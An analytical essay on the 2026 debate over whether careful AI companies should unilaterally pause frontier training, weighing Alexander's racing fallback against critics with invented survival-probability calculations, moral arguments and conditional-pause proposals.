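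Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text of Plan A, started the argument on 31 October with an essay called *Against SURA*. The initials stand for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, which makes demands of three groups that take the alignment problem seriously:

- Companies must stop, whatever they expect their competitors to do.
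- Employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its rivals.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries continue.

Alexander complains that this view includes no plan for what happens if the race goes on. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier imaginary dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, though, he sided with a supporter of pausing who proposes that America and China both slow the training of new models. The opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead, as if the proposed pause were one-sided. Alexander's new essay criticises people who do want a one-sided pause.

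His own first choice is a global pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants to keep a fallback. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) sets out the fallback's steps:

1. Careful companies race and widen their lead over the less careful ones.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one system safe.
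4. They release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander argues that some actions make a global pause more likely but leave people worse off if it never comes. Stopping alone is one of them, because it removes the careful companies from the race. Alexander also thinks stopping alone would make a global pause less likely.

He lists four beliefs that, in some combination, could justify stopping alone. One is that alignment is nearly hopeless in a race. This belief concerns an end state, because it means the fallback can't lead to a safe world. Two others, that racing uses up valuable time and that resignations help bring about a pause, concern direction. The fourth, that racing to superintelligence is evil in itself, sets a moral limit that holds even when breaking it seems likely to improve the outcome.

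### How much would stopping have to achieve?

The figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of survival with a global pause, 60% in a race with a careful leader, and 45% in a race without one. If the careful company keeps racing, a global pause has a 20% chance of happening.

| What the company does | Chance of a global pause | Survival if the race continues | Overall survival |
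|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | 20% | 60% | 66% |
| Stops, with no effect on others | 20% | 45% | 54% |
| Stops, with some effect | 30% | 45% | 58.5% |
| Stops, with enough effect to break even | 47% | 45% | 66% |

Stopping alone therefore has to add about 27 percentage points to the chance of a global pause. The general formula is

required increase = (1 − p) × (C − W) / (G − W)

where p is the chance of a global pause if the company keeps racing, and G, C and W are the chances of survival with a global pause, with a careful leader and without one. The top of the fraction is what the company gives up by leaving the race. The bottom is what people gain each time a global pause replaces a race without a careful leader.

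The result depends heavily on how much a careful leader improves the chance of survival. If that chance is 57% without a careful leader, instead of 45%, the leader adds only 3 points, and stopping has to raise the chance of a global pause by only about 7 points. The starting chance of a pause matters less. With the original 15-point advantage, lowering it from 20% to 5% raises the required increase from 27 points to 32.

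A company would need strong evidence to believe that its announcement would more than double the chance of a worldwide agreement. An increase of 7 percentage points is much easier to believe. The main disagreement about numbers is therefore over how large the careful leader's advantage is.

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thinks the difference between developers may be large, with about an 80% chance of things going right if Anthropic develops AI quickly and perhaps 60% if a competitor does. At those odds, stopping alone is a bad bet. This comparison leaves out any effect on other companies, and without such an effect stopping can only lower the chance of a good outcome. But including it wouldn't justify stopping at those odds. If a global pause would give a 90% chance of survival and has a 20% chance of happening if the company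 continues, stopping would have to raise the chance of a pause to about 73% just to break even.

A company is a poor judge of its own advantage, because a high estimate lets it keep its business. Suppose four companies each believe they are the careful one, but only one is right. A company that can't tell whether it is that one should count on only a quarter of the 15-point advantage. The required increase then falls from 27 points to about 7.

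### Is the fallback worth protecting?

The most detailed criticism of the fallback concerns Anthropic. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct that it intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. After that, it would let AI rapidly improve itself and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step to end the danger. This plan resembles the AI Leviathan, the single system that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

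Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition to spread them. He denies that the company is trying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants six points in its favour. Three concern the end state:

- Existential security is very hard to achieve, and this is one of the few fully worked-out plans for reaching it.
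- The strategy might be the best one available if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible.
- People today aren't very moral, which might give Anthropic a reason to gather power.

The other three concern direction:

- Anthropic's models have fewer everyday alignment faults than OpenAI's.
- Commercial success gives the company influence over policy.
- The company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

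The points about direction are more useful. If the risk of misalignment were negligible, a leading developer would lose most of its reason to use its lead for alignment research. If people aren't very moral, that is also a reason not to give one company's leaders so much power.

CA23's first objection is that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month. Amodei allows for only a slightly longer one, writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

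Even a year might be too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks safety probably requires international coordination. If he is right, a month of extra alignment work adds little, and the careful leader's advantage is closer to 3 points than to 15.

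Some of that advantage remains even when the lead is short. A company can be safer because its models behave better or because it employs more alignment researchers. The relevant lead is also longer if several companies cooperate. Suppose the two leading companies are two weeks apart, but both are four months ahead of the first company that would refuse to join them. If they agree to pause together, they have four months to use instead of two weeks. Alexander calls such an agreement his second choice and accepts that the companies might fail to reach it.

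Vitalik Buterin makes a different objection, that the fallback is basically the same as the openly domineering plans of some American technology entrepreneurs. In both, people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI as fast as they can, so that they will have room to act before the bad side catches up.

Only the fallback plan ends with a pause to make AI safe. Until then, both plans would look the same to an observer, and the pause would come when the developer had the most to lose by stopping. Buterin's comparison therefore gives reason to doubt that the pause would happen. If a careful leader is worth 15 points when it pauses and nothing when it doesn't, a 50% chance of pausing halves its expected advantage to 7.5 points. Stopping now would then have to add about 13 points to the chance of a global pause.

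### Would stopping bring a global pause closer?

Amodei says his race to the top works partly through recruitment. When candidates accept a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, and that the method would still work, but less powerfully, if the company weren't in the lead.

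Mowshowitz uses both admissions against him. Other companies copy the leader's pace as well as its precautions, so Anthropic pushes them to compete on both. Mowshowitz might consider that a fair exchange if he thought the precautions were good enough, but he considers them woefully inadequate. Anthropic could also give up its lead and keep some of its influence, since a company can set an example from second place.

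That is a better argument for slowing down than for closing. A company that closed could no longer hire people or develop new practices for others to copy. But if it stopped training larger models and kept studying and selling its existing ones, it might keep much of its influence.

Resignations are a separate question. Mowshowitz thinks people who leave major AI companies while raising the alarm obviously do some good. Their warnings can attract attention. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) describes a television interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans. Part of Amodei's answer was about Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned. But this attention may do nothing to bring a treaty closer.

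Whether publicity helps also depends on how the public reacts. Grace thinks that involving the public isn't very dangerous, and that some people wrongly treat it as a wild god whose awakening could lead to anything. Alexander is more pessimistic and believes SURA would make a global pause less likely. If he is right, the increase in the formula is negative, and stopping alone fails the calculation whenever the careful leader does any good.

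Mowshowitz also distinguishes between what a few people do and what would happen if everyone did the same. He agrees that a complete withdrawal by the careful companies would damage the fallback. But he expects that a reasonable amount of pressure to stop would help even the fallback, although he isn't sure the effect would be positive. He sees no reason for every person or group to prepare for both outcomes, as long as the world as a whole does.

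This matters most for the demand that employees quit. An engineer who makes models more capable and an alignment researcher who finds their faults have opposite effects on the fallback. Losing the engineer slows the company somewhat, while losing the researcher removes some of what was supposed to make it the careful developer. Someone who wants to protect the fallback could therefore encourage the engineer to quit or change jobs and the researcher to stay, but the version of SURA that Alexander describes doesn't allow this.

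### Moral limits on taking part

A person may believe that the fallback offers the best odds and still refuse to work on it. Mowshowitz thinks people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. He says he isn't a deontologist (someone who judges acts by rules rather than results), but that racing to superintelligence does look rather evil by such rules.

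Alexander accepts that some rules should hold even when breaking them looks beneficial. In *What Deontological Bars?*, also on Astral Codex Ten, he gives the example of the rule against assassinating elected leaders. A bad leader's policies may kill thousands of people, so an assassin might expect to save lives. But every leader has policies that some gun owner thinks are terrible. Without the rule, all leaders would face constant assassination attempts, and the country might collapse or become a security state. The rule exists partly because the would-be assassin may be wrong.

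The four companies that each consider themselves the careful one have a similar problem. A rule against building dangerous AI would protect everyone else from the three that are mistaken. But the rule against assassination works because almost everyone keeps it. If only the most careful companies keep a rule against building superintelligence, the least careful ones will build it.

Buterin rejects this exception. He appeals to the principle, which he learned partly from Alexander's earlier writing, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company that thought itself the good side raced, all of them would race, but if every company refused, nobody would build the dangerous system. The principle requires a company to refuse even when it expects its rivals to continue, so Alexander can't answer it just by forecasting what they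 will do.

In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's reply to Buterin. Alexander says that failing to reach a bargain doesn't oblige the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army because war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He supports the Democrats although he thinks American party politics is evil, and he stays on Twitter so that bad people don't dominate it.

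Pace offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, so a group of citizens builds a militia to overthrow it first, planning to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had already defeated the cartels should reward the militia or arrest its members too. In another, a company working on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

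The two sets of comparisons differ in who bears the danger. Ukraine's army mainly threatens the invader, whereas the citizens' militia threatens people who never agreed to its plan. A company building superintelligence is more like the militia, because in the invented example everyone on Earth has a 40% chance of dying even with a careful leader. But an AI company can't arrest its competitors, as the Mexican government in Pace's example can arrest both groups. The militia comparison is therefore more useful to a government deciding how to treat all developers than to a developer deciding whether to stop.

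Another question is whose estimate of the danger counts. The title of one response to Alexander, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, suggests that it should be the actor's own. An engineer who expected disaster would then be wrong to take a job that a more optimistic colleague could take in good conscience. This is a sensible way to assign blame but a risky rule for companies, because it gives them a reason not to look closely at the danger.

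Soares isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances. Alexander's fallback leaves room for this responsibility, since he wants companies to seek a global pause first. Outsiders can also check whether a company is meeting it. A company that says it races only because it has to should be spending heavily to make the race unnecessary, for instance by supporting a treaty and the technology to verify it.

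An absolute moral limit makes the survival calculation irrelevant to whether someone takes part. A weaker limit works as a burden of proof. Suppose a company will build dangerous AI only if doing so raises the chance of survival by at least 10 points compared with stopping. Racing gives 66%, so the company should stop if stopping would give more than 56%. To pass 56%, stopping has to raise the chance of a global pause by only about 4 points, rather than the 27 needed without the moral limit.

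### A pause that can end

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacked a weak version of the proposal, and that Alexander admits this deep in his essay. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause.

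The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is far easier than negotiating a common definition with rivals. It can adapt the definition over time so that other companies and governments can match it.

The important number in the calculation is now the chance of survival after a pause that nobody joins. That chance would still be 45% if the company never returned to the front. But if the company loses only part of its lead, it can go back to the fallback in a slightly worse position.

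| Survival if nobody follows and the company resumes | Required increase in the chance of a global pause |
|---|---|
| 45% (it never regains its lead) | 27 points |
| 55% | 11 points |
| 58% | 5 points |
| 59% | 3 points |
| 60% (the failed pause costs nothing) | none |

A conditional pause may also persuade fewer people, because a company that plans to come back seems less alarmed than one that gives up its business. It can still be the better choice. Suppose stopping for good would raise the chance of a global pause from 20% to 40%, while a conditional pause would raise it only to 28%. With a 58% chance of survival if it fails to bring about a global pause, the conditional pause gives a 67% chance of survival overall. Stopping for good gives 63%, which is worse than racing.

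Irving thinks it is a mistake to ask a company only for a promise to pause if others do. Some people would prefer such a promise, and it sounds easier to ask for, since the company stops only once its rivals have agreed. But to keep it, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they would respond, and companies don't usually do that. Irving's own proposal doesn't avoid the problem completely, because the company must eventually decide whether anyone has followed, but it makes that decision after it has already paused.

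Countries could do something similar. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The United States would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Unlike a company, a government can stop all its domestic developers at once. It also has a longer lead, perhaps six to twelve months instead of a few weeks or months.

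Anthropic has already made a short delay that didn't depend on what other developers did. Amodei reported in November that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in such a close race. But the company didn't stop its other research, and Lifland estimates from a model that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

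The delay is easy to justify because the company loses so little by it. Suppose the company is 90 days ahead, its whole 15-point advantage comes from that lead, and the delay uses up three days of it. If nobody follows, the chance of survival falls by half a point, so the delay is worthwhile if it adds slightly more than 1 point to the chance of a global pause. Unfortunately, rivals also learn little from such a small sacrifice about what the company is willing to give up. One commenter on the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be egregious and that someone would expose it.

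### Could the company return, and would rivals wait?

A conditional pause depends on the company's ability to start again. Investors may leave, and researchers who want to build more capable models may join a competitor. Suppose the chance of survival after a failed pause is 58% if the company recovers, but it has a one in four chance of never recovering. The average falls to just under 55%, and the required increase rises from 5 points to about 12. Moving staff to product work, as Irving suggests, helps the company keep its customers and income.

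Continuing to race can also close off options. The fallback requires the leader to stop just when its newest system is most valuable and its rivals are close behind. Until then, the company takes on investors and employees who expect the next model, and contracts that depend on it. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause, which shows how a company can weaken such a commitment before having to act on it. Anyone who relies on the fallback should ask now for a published trigger for stopping, and for an outside evaluator who can say when the company has reached it.

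Whether a conditional pause helps or harms can depend on its length. In this invented example, the company is three months ahead, and each month of pausing uses up 5 points of its 15-point advantage. Longer pauses persuade more people, but each extra month persuades fewer than the last.

| Length of the pause | Chance of a global pause | Survival if nobody follows | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
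| None | 20% | 60% | 66.0% |
| 1 month | 32% | 55% | 66.2% |
| 2 months | 38% | 50% | 65.2% |
| 3 months | 41% | 45% | 63.5% |

One month helps slightly and two months do harm. Any lead spent now is also unavailable for a "surgical" pause later.

Competitors might also stop, carry on as before, or use the pause to hire the company's staff and win its customers. In simple race models, removing one team makes the others more careful, so the 45% chance of survival without a careful leader may be too low. If rivals know when the company will resume, they can simply wait. It would be better to renew the pause in short steps, each conditional on something outsiders can check, such as a competitor letting inspectors confirm that it has postponed a training run.

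Some of a competitor's employees might press it to stop too. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 frontier AI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. But the letter didn't ask any company to stop alone, so the signatures are only weak evidence that rivals would follow a company that did.

### What if survival isn't all that matters?

The calculation counts every surviving world as equally good, which few people believe. Suppose someone fears that whichever company wins the race will have far too much power, and therefore values survival after a race at only 80% of survival after a global pause. The required increase then falls from 27 points to about 18. It rises to about 44 points for someone who trusts the careful leader and thinks a rival's victory would bring a tyranny worth only half as much. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian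 states must not build AI first also favors a larger required increase.

Some of the disagreement would disappear if people agreed on the facts. Alexander would have little reason to protect the fallback if he became convinced that alignment was hopeless in a race, and Lifland would have less reason to insist on an agreement with China if he believed that an extra year of work would make superintelligence safe. A related exchange suggests that such arguments can change minds. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) report that they revised their statements privately in response to each other, convinced each other on many points, and ended up much closer together. But they are only two people, and they chose to debate each other.

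A strict moral limit wouldn't change in this way. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to help build a system that might kill everyone would also reject Irving's conditional pause, because the company promises to resume if nobody follows. A board should find out whether any member holds this view before it spends a month refining its estimates.

### Observations that would change the answer

The company can decide in advance which events would make it reconsider.

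| Observation | What it changes | Case for pausing |
|---|---|---|
| The lead over the first rival that would refuse to pause shrinks to a few weeks | The careful leader's advantage falls | Stronger |
| The company breaks a promise to hold back a dangerous model | The careful leader's advantage falls | Stronger |
| A rival matches a short pause and lets outsiders check | The chance of a global pause rises | Stronger |
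| Rivals speed up and hire the company's researchers | Survival after a failed pause falls | Weaker |
| A few weeks of intensive alignment work produce large gains | The careful leader's advantage rises | Weaker |

The last observation needs qualifying, because a company could also make those gains during a pause. If a month of alignment work by the reassigned staff raised the chance of survival by more than losing the lead reduced it, the pause would be worthwhile even if no other developer paused.

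Rivals' behaviour is the hardest to interpret. According to the commenter who estimated the odds at 80% and 60%, OpenAI also had to slow down by around six weeks in the autumn because of safety problems. A company that pauses may wrongly conclude that its example worked when a rival slows down for its own reasons, so it should ask the rival to state publicly what it is matching and for how long.

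A board that accepted the original numbers, and had no moral objection to taking part, should reject stopping for good. It should consider a conditional pause of about a month, provided the company kept its staff and customers and an outsider could verify the pause. But the expected gain in the one-month example is only 0.2 points, far smaller than the likely errors in the estimates. Before starting, the board could privately ask its closest competitors what they would need to see before pausing too. If they named conditions the company could meet, the case for pausing would become much stronger. If they refused to discuss it, the company would have learned this without giving up any of its lead.
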